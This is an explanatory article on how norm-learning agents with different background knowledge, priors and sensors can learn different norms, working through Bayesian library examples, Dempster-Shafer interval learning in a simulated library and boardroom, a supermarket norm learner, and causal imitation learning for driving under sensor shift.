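# How agents with different background knowledge and sensors learn norms

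## What a learned norm is and how two learners can differ

An agent learns norms by working out from what it sees and hears which actions a community requires, forbids or permits. People do this when they start a new job or move abroad, and roboticists and AI researchers have been trying to build machines that can do it too. Two agents that watch the same community may learn different norms. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give the example of two observers in a library. One concludes after watching for a while that talking is prohibited, while the other has heard several people chatting at the checkout counter and concludes that it is permitted. Both conclusions are reasonable, and the paper attributes such disagreements to differences in the learners' background knowledge and sensory capabilities.

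*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem in a care home. A new employee and a care robot there both have to learn unwritten rules about where to walk and when to change the television channel. If they learn different rules, each will look to the other like a rule-breaker. On a road, such differences can cause a collision. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) describes two companies' robotaxis competing in the same city. Cars that have learned different rules about who goes first at a junction may both go, or both wait.

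### Norms, contexts and sanctions

A norm is a standard, shared in a community, that requires, forbids or permits an action in a given context. These three basic kinds of norm are called obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as an expression with slots for the kind of norm, the context and the action. "Yelling is forbidden in the library" fills the slots with *forbidden*, *library* and *yelling*.

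In everyday speech, calling an action permitted suggests that skipping it would also be fine. Logicians use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lays out the traditional scheme, in which an action is permissible whenever there is no obligation to refrain from it. Every obligatory action is then permissible too, and actions that are neither obligatory nor forbidden are called "optional". On this reading "permitted" means "not forbidden", so the two library observers contradict each other if they are talking about the same place. Two learners are in norm conflict when they classify the same action in the same context differently.

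The main difficulty is often telling whether two learners are talking about the same context. A context is the setting in which a norm applies, such as a library reading room or a boardroom, and its boundaries are not marked. Sarathy and colleagues point out that a single library holds several overlapping contexts, including the checkout desk and the conference rooms, and a norm need not have the same force in all of them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), by Malle, Bello and Scheutz, adds that context depends not only on place but also on the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the observer's own role. An observer who hears people chatting at the checkout desk and concludes that talking is permitted in the library has assumed that the desk is representative of the whole building. That assumption may be wrong, but the observer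 could not discover the error from the chatting alone.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* uses a working definition on which an instruction is a norm only if enough members of a community follow it and demand that the others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm in this sense, but putting milk in it is just a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes the same distinction, using the example of tooth-brushing, a habit that people would keep up whatever they expected others to do. It reports the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people conform to a social norm because they expect others to conform and believe others think they ought to.

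A norm can also be in force while almost nobody visibly follows it. The encyclopedia's example is the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described during a famine. Starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share a catch. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found very few, but without a norm of sharing the hunters would have had little reason to hunt alone.

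A learner must infer norms mostly from behaviour. Prohibitions are especially hard to detect this way, because a person who complies with one typically does nothing observable. Someone reading silently, for example, may be obeying a rule against talking or may just be reading. Sanctions help because they are visible responses, such as rebukes or penalties, to actions the community disapproves of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes sanctions ranging from disapproving body language through gossip and ostracism to physical violence.

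Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, use a scene in a foreign cafeteria to show how a sanction can be evidence of a norm. One diner carries a tray to the far end of the room to return it, perhaps because of a norm or perhaps because they like returning trays. A second diner leaves a tray on the table, which counts against a norm. Then a third person loudly scolds the second, which makes the norm likely again. In Tan and Ong's model, a norm is a hidden cause of behaviour that everyone in the setting shares, whereas desires belong to individuals. A newcomer can therefore learn a good deal about the norm from watching three strangers, even if they learn very little about what a fourth wants.

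Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Malle, Bello and Scheutz leave sanctions out because a norm that a community upheld without ever having to punish anyone would still be a norm. Including sanctions is a drawback for studying learners, because it confuses the norm with one kind of evidence for it. That evidence can be scarce even where the norm is strong. Malle and colleagues observe that people voice disapproval less often in societies with high compliance, so a learner that relies on rebukes would have little to learn from where almost everyone complies.

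### Four places where learners can differ

A learner is an agent that infers norms from what it observes, is told or is punished for. It reasons from this evidence to a rule it never sees directly, much as a doctor reasons from test results to a disorder. Learners can differ in four parts of this reasoning.

Two learners can differ in their hypothesis space, the set of norms each can consider. Suppose a robot has a single label, "library", for everything inside the front door. "No talking, except at the checkout desk" is not among the norms it can consider, so it could watch for a year without learning that norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states more generally that evidence supports a hypothesis only in comparison with the alternatives somebody has formulated, and that an alternative nobody has thought of may do better on the same evidence.

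Two learners can also differ in their priors, the probabilities they give to candidate norms before seeing the evidence. A visitor who grew up with silent libraries will have a higher prior for a ban on talking than someone who knows libraries as places for toddler groups and homework clubs. Background knowledge influences these priors and also helps determine which norms a learner can think of.

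The likelihood is how probable the learner takes an observation to be if a given norm holds. It is rarely 0 or 1, since people break rules and also keep quiet in places where they are free to talk. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses likelihoods that make compliant actions more probable and violations less probable. The likelihood also includes the learner's assumptions about its sensors. In the encyclopedia's medical example, a white cell count bears on a diagnosis only when combined with assumptions about how each possible disorder affects the count. Similarly, "no speech detected" is much weaker evidence of silence if the robot's microphone is poor.

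The last of the four is the observations the learner receives. Two learners may stand in different corners or visit at different hours, or one may have a camera but no microphone. Sensors therefore affect both what data a learner receives and how it should interpret them.

People also differ in these ways. Tan and Ong note that their participants had different priors and differed in how much they thought norms influence action, and suspect that some may have used an entirely different model.

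Bayes' rule is the standard formula for putting the parts together. It turns a prior into a posterior, the probability that the learner gives to a candidate norm after the evidence. The form that compares two rival hypotheses is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Write F for "talking is forbidden", N for "talking is not forbidden" and e for the evidence, and read the vertical bar as "given". The same rule is then:

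P(F | e) / P(N | e) = [P(e | F) / P(e | N)] × [P(F) / P(N)]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and the evidence affects the result only through this ratio. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so odds of 3 (3 to 1) correspond to a probability of 3/4.

### Ten people in a library

In an invented example, a learner observes ten people in a library. Two talk and eight stay quiet. The learner assumes that a person talks with probability 0.1 if talking is prohibited and 0.5 if it is not.

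Each talker is then evidence against the prohibition and multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Each quiet person is evidence for it and multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. For the whole group the likelihood ratio is 0.2² × 1.8⁸, or about 4.4. Even though two of the ten people are talking, the group fits a ban on talking better than it fits a community where half the people talk.

Suppose learner A starts undecided, with a prior of 0.5 that talking is prohibited. Its prior odds are 1, its posterior odds are 4.4, and its posterior is 0.82. Learner B has seen the same ten people and makes the same assumptions about how people behave, but it started with a prior of 0.1, perhaps because most of the libraries it knows are noisy. Its prior odds are 1 to 9, its posterior odds are about 0.49, and its posterior is 0.33. The evidence multiplied both learners' odds by 4.4. A now considers a prohibition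 more likely than not, while B still considers it less likely because it started with lower odds.

Learner C also starts at 0.5, like A, but it can detect where people are standing and notices that both talkers were at the checkout desk. It treats the desk as a separate context and excludes them. The eight quiet people who remain give a likelihood ratio of 1.8⁸, or about 110, so C assigns the prohibition a posterior of 0.99. Unlike A's posterior, C's applies only to a ban on talking away from the desk. C has not yet concluded anything about talking at the desk.

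Seeing where people stand helps C only if it considers norms that depend on location. Suppose C includes all ten people in the calculation and gives equal priors to three candidates: talking is prohibited everywhere, prohibited everywhere except at the desk, or prohibited nowhere. Where no prohibition applies, people again talk with probability 0.5. The norm with the exception then has a posterior probability of 0.95, the blanket ban 0.04 and no ban 0.01. Without the second candidate, C gets the same likelihood ratio as A, 4.4, even though it knows where everyone stood.

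A difference in the likelihood can have just as drastic an effect. Learner D has A's prior of 0.5 and the same record of two talkers and eight quiet people, but it knows that its microphone picks up only half of the people who talk and never mistakes silence for speech. The chance that D records any given person as talking is 0.05 under the prohibition and 0.25 without it. A recorded talker still multiplies the odds of the prohibition by 0.2, but a person recorded as quiet multiplies them by only 0.95/0.75, about 1.27, because some of those quiet people were probably talking. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.4 to about 0.27, and D's posterior for the prohibition is 0.21, against A's 0.82. D would be discounting good evidence if its microphone actually worked perfectly, and A would be badly overconfident if its own microphone missed half the talkers without A knowing.

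All of these sums also depend on the assumption that the ten people decide independently whether to talk. But two people talking at a desk are quite likely talking to each other. A learner that counted them as one conversation would multiply by 0.2 once instead of twice, and with A's prior it would reach 0.96. So the choice of what to count as a single observation is part of the likelihood, and two sensible learners could make it differently.

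The beliefs of A and B would converge if they kept observing the same people together, because each new observation multiplies both learners' odds by the same factor. This does not hold for every pair of learners above. Some norm learners do not use Bayes' rule. The method of Sarathy and colleagues needs no prior and gives each norm a pair of numbers instead of a single probability. They tested it on two simulated robots that differ only in how reliably each can tell which room it is in.

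## Two robots that learn library rules with different context detectors

Two simulated robots, Agent 1 and Agent 2, walk through a library and into a boardroom, receiving the same observations in the same order. Agent 1 always detects which room it is in. Agent 2 does too, except around the doorway, where it counts its observations towards the norms of both rooms. By the end of the walk, Agent 2 is more certain than Agent 1 about whether talking is permitted in the library, but its answer is further from what people say about libraries. Agent 2 can be both more certain and more wrong because of how Sarathy and colleagues have their agents keep track of evidence.

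### Belief, plausibility and the gap between them

A single probability may not show how much evidence it is based on. An agent that has never seen a library might give "talking is permitted" a probability of 0.5, and so might an agent that has questioned a thousand visitors and found them evenly divided. Belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can distinguish these two cases. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls his idea that a person might commit some of their belief to single hypotheses and the rest only to groups of hypotheses.

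In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) gives the example of a friend, Betty, who tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. He thinks she is reliable with probability 0.9. If she is reliable, the limb fell, but it may have fallen even if she is not. Her testimony therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that the limb fell, but a belief of 0, not 0.1, that it didn't. The remaining 0.1 is assigned to "fell or did not fall", because her testimony gives no basis for dividing it between the two.

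The portion of belief placed on a set of possibilities is called its mass. The masses add up to 1, and two numbers follow from them for any statement A:

belief in A = the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A

plausibility of A = 1 − belief in not-A

Belief adds up the evidence that specifically supports A, while plausibility adds up all the evidence that does not contradict A. The uncertainty interval runs from belief to plausibility, so it is [0.9, 1] for "a limb fell" and [0, 0.1] for "no limb fell".

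The same method works for norms. Suppose a learner is considering three candidates: a ban on talking everywhere in the library, a ban everywhere except at the checkout desk, and no ban. It sees a "No talking" sign in the reading room and trusts the sign to degree 0.8. The sign fits both bans equally well, so the learner assigns 0.8 to the pair and the remaining 0.2 to the set of all three candidates. Its interval for "talking is banned in the reading room" is then [0.8, 1]. Its interval for "talking is banned everywhere" is [0, 1], because it has no evidence about the desk. A Bayesian learner would have to divide its probability between the two bans, which requires a prior.

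Sarathy and colleagues chose belief functions because they can put weight on sets of hypotheses, which lets them represent ignorance and ambiguity, and because they don't need priors, which are hard to justify for a learner new to a community. The case against Bayes' rule is weaker than this suggests. A Bayesian can also track the amount of evidence, by holding a probability distribution over the share of people who would permit talking that narrows as answers come in. The two approaches can also reach the same answer. Shafer used both to judge which part of his house was built first, from clues such as an inadequate footing and some stubs in the attic, and got 0.98 each time.

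Shafer calls a learner's hypothesis space its frame of discernment. Belief functions are no better than Bayes' rule at finding a norm missing from that frame.

### Norms with intervals attached

The 2017 format attaches an uncertainty interval to each norm and shortens the kind of norm to an operator: O for obligatory, F for forbidden or P for permissible. To illustrate, Sarathy and colleagues give an agent these norms, among others, for the library:

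- O, library, quiet: [0.9, 1]
- F, library, yelling: [0.9, 1]
- O, library, talking: [0, 0.3]
- F, library, talking: [0.3, 0.6]

The centre of the interval is the agent's estimate of whether the norm applies, and a wider interval means the agent has less evidence. This agent is confident that people must be quiet and fairly confident that nobody is obliged to talk, but it is undecided about whether talking is forbidden.

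The agent learns norms in batches called norm frames. All the norms in a frame share a context and an operator, so permissions for the library form one frame and prohibitions another. This simplifies the computation, but an agent that learned both frames could contradict itself. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", an interval of [0.3, 0.6] for a ban on talking implies an interval of [0.4, 0.7] for permission to talk, and the algorithm doesn't enforce this relation.

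Each piece of evidence is a data instance, which consists of a norm frame, a source, the source's endorsement of every norm in the frame, and a weight for the source. The source might be a visitor, a librarian or a sign on the wall. An endorsement is 1 if the source indicates that the norm is true, 0 if it indicates that the norm is false, and blank if the learner can't tell. The weight reflects how reliable the source is and how reliably the learner detected the context at that moment, so it can differ between robots with different sensors.

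Inferring endorsements from behaviour is the least reliable step, because silence is ambiguous. Sarathy and colleagues suggest treating a quiet visitor as endorsing the obligation to be quiet. Their simulation avoids the problem because its "observations" are people's answers to direct questions about what is allowed. It therefore tests how an agent accumulates opinions about norms, but not the harder step of inferring those opinions from behaviour.

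### What people said about the rooms

The answers came from two experiments with online participants, which *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. In the first, 100 people each looked at four photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library, a boardroom or a jogging path, and had 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some listed actions that are allowed there, some listed actions that are not allowed, and some listed actions that people are supposed to do.

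Of those asked about permissions in the library, 84% mentioned reading, 68% studying and 32% being quiet. The researchers then took the seven most common permissions for each of the study's eight scenes. Only five actions were in the top seven for more than one scene.

In the second experiment, 360 people judged actions instead of thinking them up. Each scene came with fourteen actions, seven that were favourites for that scene in the first experiment and seven that were favourites for other scenes. For the library, people said yes to 99% of its own permitted actions and 43% of those from other scenes. Across all the scenes, the figures were 97.2% and 66.1%. This is good evidence that a norm learner needs to know where it is, since people often don't consider an action permissible in one place even if they readily call it permissible in another.

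Talking was imported from the restaurant list. In the library, 42% of participants said it was permitted, compared with everyone in the boardroom. The 2017 table labels these shares "consensus", but people were split on talking in the library. A learner that adopted any single verdict on it would disagree with a large minority.

The photographs also made it clear to participants whether they were in a library, so the human data show what people believe when they know where they are.

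### How one answer changes the interval

The agent starts each norm at [0, 1], complete ignorance. It then goes through the data instances one at a time and, for each norm in the frame, mixes its old interval with what the new instance supports:

new belief = p1 × old belief + p2 × Bel(N | d)

new plausibility = p1 × old plausibility + p2 × Pl(N | d)

N is the norm and d is the data instance. The weights p1 and p2 are at least 0 and add up to 1. This update replaces Dempster's rule, the older method for combining independent testimony. *Conditioning and updating evidence* (Kulasekere, Premaratne and colleagues, 2004) proposed this kind of weighted update, in which p1 expresses the inertia of the existing evidence and p2 its flexibility. Scheutz later worked with some of the same engineers on *A Dempster-Shafer theoretic conditional approach to evidence updating* (2009), which deals with combining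 "hard" data (roughly, sensor readings) and "soft" data (roughly, human reports).

The conditional terms come from Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

N ∩ d means "d is true and the norm holds", and d \ N means "d is true and the norm does not hold". The formulas give the lowest and highest results of conditioning on d, in the usual way, every ordinary probability function that fits inside the current intervals. The first formula finds the lowest result by assigning as little probability as possible to N ∩ d and as much as possible to d \ N, and the second does the reverse to find the highest.

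Fagin and Halpern demonstrate the idea on an old puzzle. One of three prisoners has been picked at random to be pardoned, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die, and the jailer truthfully names *b*. If *a* is the one pardoned, the jailer could have named either *b* or *c*, and nobody knows how he chooses. If he would always have named *c*, then *a* is now certain to die. If he would always have named *b*, then *a* has a 1/2 chance of being pardoned. Fagin and Halpern's formulas give the range [0, 1/2]. Dempster's older method of conditioning gives exactly 1/2, because it amounts to assuming that the jailer names *b* whenever he can.

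The formulas are easy to apply to survey answers. A participant's yes and no answers to fourteen questions form a string of 1s and 0s, and the frame of discernment contains all 16,384 possible strings. If the participant said yes to talking, no part of d is compatible with talking being impermissible, so the conditional belief and plausibility are both 1 and the answer contributes [1, 1]. A no contributes [0, 0]. A blank answer has belief 0 and plausibility 1, so it contributes [0, 1].

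Suppose p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.1, and the agent's interval starts at [0, 1]. A yes changes it to [0.1, 1], and a no then changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. The width shrinks from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, as it would after two yeses. A blank next would widen the interval slightly, to [0.081, 0.91].

The interval's width therefore depends on how many definite answers the agent has processed and how heavily it weighted them. Disagreement among the people answering affects the interval's centre, not its width. Agent 1's interval is 0.37 wide both for reading in the library, which everyone permits, and for talking there, which people disagree about. Sarathy and colleagues write at one point that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement in the human data, but their own results don't support this.

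The method avoids priors, but choosing p1 and p2 allows some of the same freedom as choosing priors. If p2 is 0.5, a yes followed by a no leaves the agent at [0.25, 0.5], and a no followed by a yes leaves it at [0.5, 0.75]. Two agents with perfect sensors could therefore hear the same two people in a different order and lean in opposite directions. They could also differ because their designers set p2 differently. With a small p2 and well-shuffled answers, order hardly matters. In the companion paper, Sarathy and colleagues ran the algorithm on 30 people's answers about the library and 30 about the jogging path, and a single pass ended close to where many randomly ordered passes did.

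As evidence accumulates, this kind of learner's interval narrows around the share of people who say yes. An agent that had heard everybody's opinion on talking would have an interval near 0.42, and someone would still have to decide whether that counts as permission. The Bayesian learner of the ten-person library differs because it treats a prohibition as a fact that either holds or doesn't, so enough evidence would take its posterior close to 0 or 1.

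### From the library to the boardroom

For the walk, Sarathy and colleagues gave the agents six permissions to learn in each room. The agents got data on reading, talking, walking and listening for both rooms. They got data on using computers only for the library and on drinking only for the boardroom, so that they would also have to cope with missing evidence. The table shows the share of people who called each action permissible and the interval each agent held at the end.

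| Action and room | People who permit it | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, library | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Reading, boardroom | 0.93 | [0.59, 0.95] | [0.73, 0.95] |
| Listening, library | 0.96 | [0.61, 0.98] | [0.77, 0.99] |
| Listening, boardroom | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.76, 0.99] |
| Talking, library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
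| Walking, library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers, library | 0.95 | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
| Drinking, library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
| Drinking, boardroom | 0.72 | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

Agent 1's interval for talking in the library contains the human figure of 0.42. Agent 2's interval is narrower, with a width of 0.21 against 0.37, and lies entirely above 0.42. Near the doorway, Agent 2 also counted answers about the boardroom, where everyone accepts talking, towards the library. The extra answers made Agent 2 more certain because every definite answer narrows the interval, even if it is about another room.

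The same pattern holds across the table. Agent 1's interval contains the human figure in all ten rows that have one, while Agent 2's misses it in six. Three of those misses are trivial, at 0.03 or less. The other three are larger, and they are for talking in both rooms and walking in the library. Talking and walking are the activities on which opinion differs most between the rooms.

Sarathy and colleagues do not give their values for p1 and p2, but the printed intervals are regular enough to estimate the doorway's effect. Agent 2's library intervals are close to 0.6 times Agent 1's interval plus 0.4 times the boardroom figure. For talking, that gives 0.6 × [0.27, 0.64] + 0.4 × 1, or [0.56, 0.78], against the printed [0.57, 0.78]. For drinking in the library, about which Agent 1 knew nothing, it gives [0.29, 0.89], exactly as printed. So boardroom answers make up about two fifths of Agent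 2's estimates for the library.

The exception is the row for computers in the library, where Agent 2 is *less* certain than Agent 1. The boardroom answers contained nothing about computers. Agent 2 counted those blanks as library data, and each one widened its interval. Sarathy and colleagues had predicted both that an agent unsure of its context would be less certain about the norms and that double-counting would narrow its intervals. These predictions conflict, and which one holds for an action depends on whether the other room supplies answers or blanks.

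The direction of the walk also matters. Agent 2's boardroom norms were affected less than its library norms because the stray library answers came early and later boardroom answers diluted them. If Agent 2 had walked the other way, the same arithmetic would put its interval for talking in the library at about [0.41, 0.63], just wide enough to include 0.42. With the actual route, a second period in the library, as long as the first and well away from the door, would change the interval from [0.57, 0.78] to about [0.48, 0.55]. The error would shrink over time, but each trip through the doorway would bring some of it back.

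Belief functions already offer a way to avoid Agent 2's overconfidence. An agent that is only half sure an answer belongs to the library could record a yes as [0.5, 1] instead of [1, 1], leaving half of the mass uncommitted. If Agent 2 had recorded every boardroom yes around the doorway this way, its interval for talking in the library would have ended near [0.36, 0.78]. That interval includes the human figure and is appropriately wide for an agent that doesn't know where it is.

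The simulation is weak evidence about robots. Its results come from single runs, and the experimenters chose when Agent 2 would be unsure, so the uncertainty didn't come from a real sensor failing. The agents also learned only permissions, not obligations or prohibitions. But the simulation does show that a difference in context detection alone can produce different norms, because the agents shared everything else, including all their observations.

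### Whether the two agents agree

Sarathy and colleagues propose that agents that use this format could compare what they have learned. They suggest that the agents agree if their intervals overlap, or if the centres of their intervals are close together.

The two agents' intervals for talking in the library overlap between 0.57 and 0.64, so they agree by the first check. But the intervals' centres are about 0.46 for Agent 1 and 0.68 for Agent 2, so if each had to act on its best estimate, Agent 1 would keep quiet and Agent 2 would talk. That is a norm conflict in practice, although Agent 1 might reasonably decline to give a verdict because its interval extends well above 0.5.

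The overlap check is too easy to pass. The two agents' intervals overlap in all twelve rows of the table, so by this test they never disagree. A robot that has just been switched on has an interval of [0, 1], which overlaps with every other interval, so it would count as agreeing with any community. Even a fair amount of evidence doesn't help much. If 30% of people permit an action in one community and 80% permit it in another, a learner from each with as many observations as Agent 1 would have intervals of roughly [0.19, 0.56] and [0.50, 0.87], which still overlap.

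Comparing centres works better but needs a definition of "close", which the paper does not give. The agents' centres are 0.22 apart for talking in the library and 0.20 apart for walking there, but the agents lean in opposite directions on talking, while both lean towards permitting walking and would behave alike. A check for norm conflict therefore has to determine which side of the decision threshold each agent is on. It should also report when an interval straddles the threshold, since the agent may then have too little evidence for either verdict.

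Finding the conflict would not tell the agents what caused it. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that Agent 2 could compare its intervals with human survey figures and then correct its beliefs or improve its context detection, although a robot in a real library will rarely have a survey to use. Since both agents already have all the observations, they would need to exchange the room labels they had attached to them. If Agent 2 adopted Agent 1's labels and started again with the same weights, it would arrive at Agent 1's intervals. But it would first have to suspect that its labels were the problem, and neither agent knows that the other senses the doorway differently. Sarathy and colleagues leave that kind of self-knowledge to future work.

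### Explicit norms in a supermarket

Two years later, Malle, Scheutz and Paul Bello wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that there was still no solid computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. In 2025, Scheutz's laboratory returned to the problem with a much simpler learner. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, by Scheutz and Little, distinguishes two ways of teaching norms to a machine. An implicit learner picks up acceptable behaviour without representing any norm. For example, it may use demonstrations to infer a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and then learn by trial and error to earn a high score. An explicit learner stores norms as statements, such as "one must pay before leaving".

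Scheutz and Little favour explicit learning, partly because an explicit learner can cite its norms when it has to justify an action. They also argue that an implicit learner can represent only a choice of action, not a conflict between norms. If they are right, two implicit learners that behaved differently would have no norm entries to compare, so they could not use even the crude checks of 2017.

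Their new learner watches shoppers in a simulated supermarket and follows a deliberately strict rule that doesn't use intervals. If it has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen shoppers do different things in the same state, it treats all of them as permitted. It treats anything it has not seen as forbidden unless it gets instruction or evidence to the contrary.

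The first test was to fetch a shopping basket. The store has 437 grid squares, of which 349 are accessible and not the goal. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had a single obligatory action for 278 of them. With so few choices left, it completed the task almost every time from the start of its own practice, while an unconstrained learner needed around 1,500 practice runs to do well. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the demonstrator was a trained agent that had already done 2,500 practice runs with penalties for breaking norms.

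Most of those 278 obligations, such as stepping north from a particular square, are not norms in the ordinary sense, because customers don't demand them of each other. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one available. Their second algorithm gets closer to real norms by looking for changes that different shopping trips have in common. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave.

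Under the strict rule, learners can also disagree because they have seen different demonstrations. One that has watched a single customer turn left at the entrance will think turning left is obligatory, while one that has also watched a customer turn right will think both are permitted. If they pooled their demonstrations, they would learn identical norms, because the rule ignores the order of events. Mistakes about context are harder to undo than they were in 2017. Recording one action in the wrong square can turn an obligation into a permission, and no later observation will reverse the change.

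The rule also assumes that the learner can detect whatever the shoppers were responding to. Suppose shoppers always stop at a certain aisle when the floor is wet and walk on when it is dry. A learner that cannot detect water would see people both stopping and walking on in what looked like the same state, and conclude that both were permitted.

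## Learning driving rules from a demonstrator with other sensors

A robot that can't detect a wet floor will misread the shoppers who stop because of it. Self-driving cars can have the same problem. Engineers often train them by imitation learning, in which software copies an expert's behaviour from recorded demonstrations, and the expert may have reacted to something the recordings leave out.

Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, give the example of drones that film motorway traffic. The footage shows positions and speeds but not indicator lights. Suppose that whenever a car in the slow lane signals, the driver behind it in the fast lane brakes and the car pulls out. Without a signal, neither happens. In the footage, cars pull out only when the driver behind brakes. A learner could conclude that nobody will pull out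 in front of it as long as it keeps accelerating, which would cause crashes. The indicator is a confounder, a hidden common cause of the braking and the lane change that makes one look like the cause of the other.

According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the performance guarantees of standard imitation methods hold only if the expert and the imitator have the same observations.

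### A rule about signals that looks like a rule about exits

Suppose the drivers in a community follow one rule, which is to yield whenever the car ahead signals and never otherwise. Cars signal in 80% of encounters near exits and 10% of encounters elsewhere. A learner has recordings that show each encounter's location and whether the driver yielded, but not the signals. Its best guess is "yield near exits and nowhere else". That rule is wrong in 20% of encounters near exits, because the car ahead doesn't signal, and in 10% of encounters elsewhere, because it does. If half of all encounters are near exits, the learner is wrong in 15% of all encounters.

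A second learner that can see the signals would learn the right rule from the same encounters. The two learners would then be in norm conflict over every car that doesn't signal near an exit and every car that signals elsewhere. The first learner would also mistake a fifth of the drivers near exits for rule-breakers, although those drivers are following the rule.

Many imitation methods copy the expert's frequencies instead of picking the most common action. Such a learner would yield at random in 80% of encounters near exits and 10% elsewhere. Because its yielding would be unrelated to the signals, it would err more often, in 32% of encounters near exits and 18% elsewhere. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes an extreme case in which drone data omits the front car's tail light. An imitator that reproduces the expert's frequencies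 exactly earns an average reward of 0.5, while the expert always earns 1.

Now move the first learner to a road where cars signal in 30% of encounters, whether or not there is an exit nearby. "Yield near exits" is wrong there in 70% of encounters near exits and 30% elsewhere. If half of the encounters are again near exits, that is 50% overall, no better than tossing a coin. "Never yield" would have been wrong in only 30%, even though it was the worse rule on the first road, with 45% errors. (These figures count all errors equally, but failing to yield is usually the more dangerous one.)

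More demonstrations from the first road would make the learner surer that drivers near exits yield 80% of the time, but would not help it learn when they yield. The standard error of its estimate would fall from 4 percentage points with 100 encounters near exits to 0.4 with 10,000. The learner could hypothesize that drivers yield to signals, or that they just happen to yield in 80% of encounters near exits and 10% elsewhere. If the first hypothesis includes the correct signalling rates, both give the recorded locations and actions the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1 however long the recording is, so the learner's preference between them depends entirely on its prior. A learner that already knew what indicators are for would probably guess correctly.

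*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports the same reversal under changed conditions, in simulated robots trained to get through mazes by imitating an expert. In one task the expert knew which way an ant-like robot was facing, while the imitators had only a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. While the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, ordinary imitators did about as well as imitators that ignored the compass, and sometimes better. When the wind changed, all four ordinary methods fell to 0% success in both ant mazes. The best compass-ignoring method succeeded in 91% of runs in the medium maze and 59% in the large one, slightly above the expert's 88% and 56%. Testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. The designers needed a causal diagram of the task to know that the imitators should ignore the compass.

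### What the recordings determine

Etesami and Geiger's model has separate sensor readings for the demonstrator (Y_D), the spectator who records the demonstration (Y_S) and the target agent that will eventually act (Y_T), all of which depend on the true state of the world, X. The demonstrator chooses an action A based on Y_D, and the outcome Z depends on A and X. Etesami and Geiger assume that actions have the same effects for the demonstrator and the target agent, and that the designers know how the spectator's and the target agent's sensors respond to each state.

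For imitation, the central equation is:

P(a, y_S) = Σ P(y_S | y_D) × P(a, y_D), summed over all values of y_D

The left side is how often action a occurs together with the recorded reading y_S. The unknown is P(a, y_D), how often the demonstrator saw y_D and did a. Each possible recorded reading gives one equation, and each possible reading of the demonstrator's sensors adds one unknown. If there are as many equations as unknowns and no equation follows from the others, the system has a single solution. If there are too few equations, a range of policies (rules for choosing actions) fits the recordings.

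In the exits example, the driver can have two readings near an exit, "signal" and "no signal", but the recording has only one. Let p be the share of these encounters in which the car ahead signals and the driver yields, and q the share in which the driver yields without a signal. The recording shows only that p + q = 0.8. Suppose the learner finds out from another source that cars signal in 80% of encounters near exits. Then q can't exceed 0.2, so p must be between 0.6 and 0.8. The recording fits both extremes equally well. If p = 0.8, drivers yield exactly when they see a signal, and if p = 0.6, they yield to every car that doesn't signal and to only three quarters of those that do.

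Even a poor sensor would settle the matter. Suppose the drone had a camera that reported 70% of lit indicators as lit, but also 20% of unlit ones. There would then be two equations:

0.7p + 0.2q = 0.56

0.3p + 0.8q = 0.24

The only solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0, which is the true rule. To find it, the learner would need to know the camera's error rates and have enough footage to estimate the right-hand sides. More demonstrations help here because they can average out noise in the readings, though they couldn't supply a missing reading.

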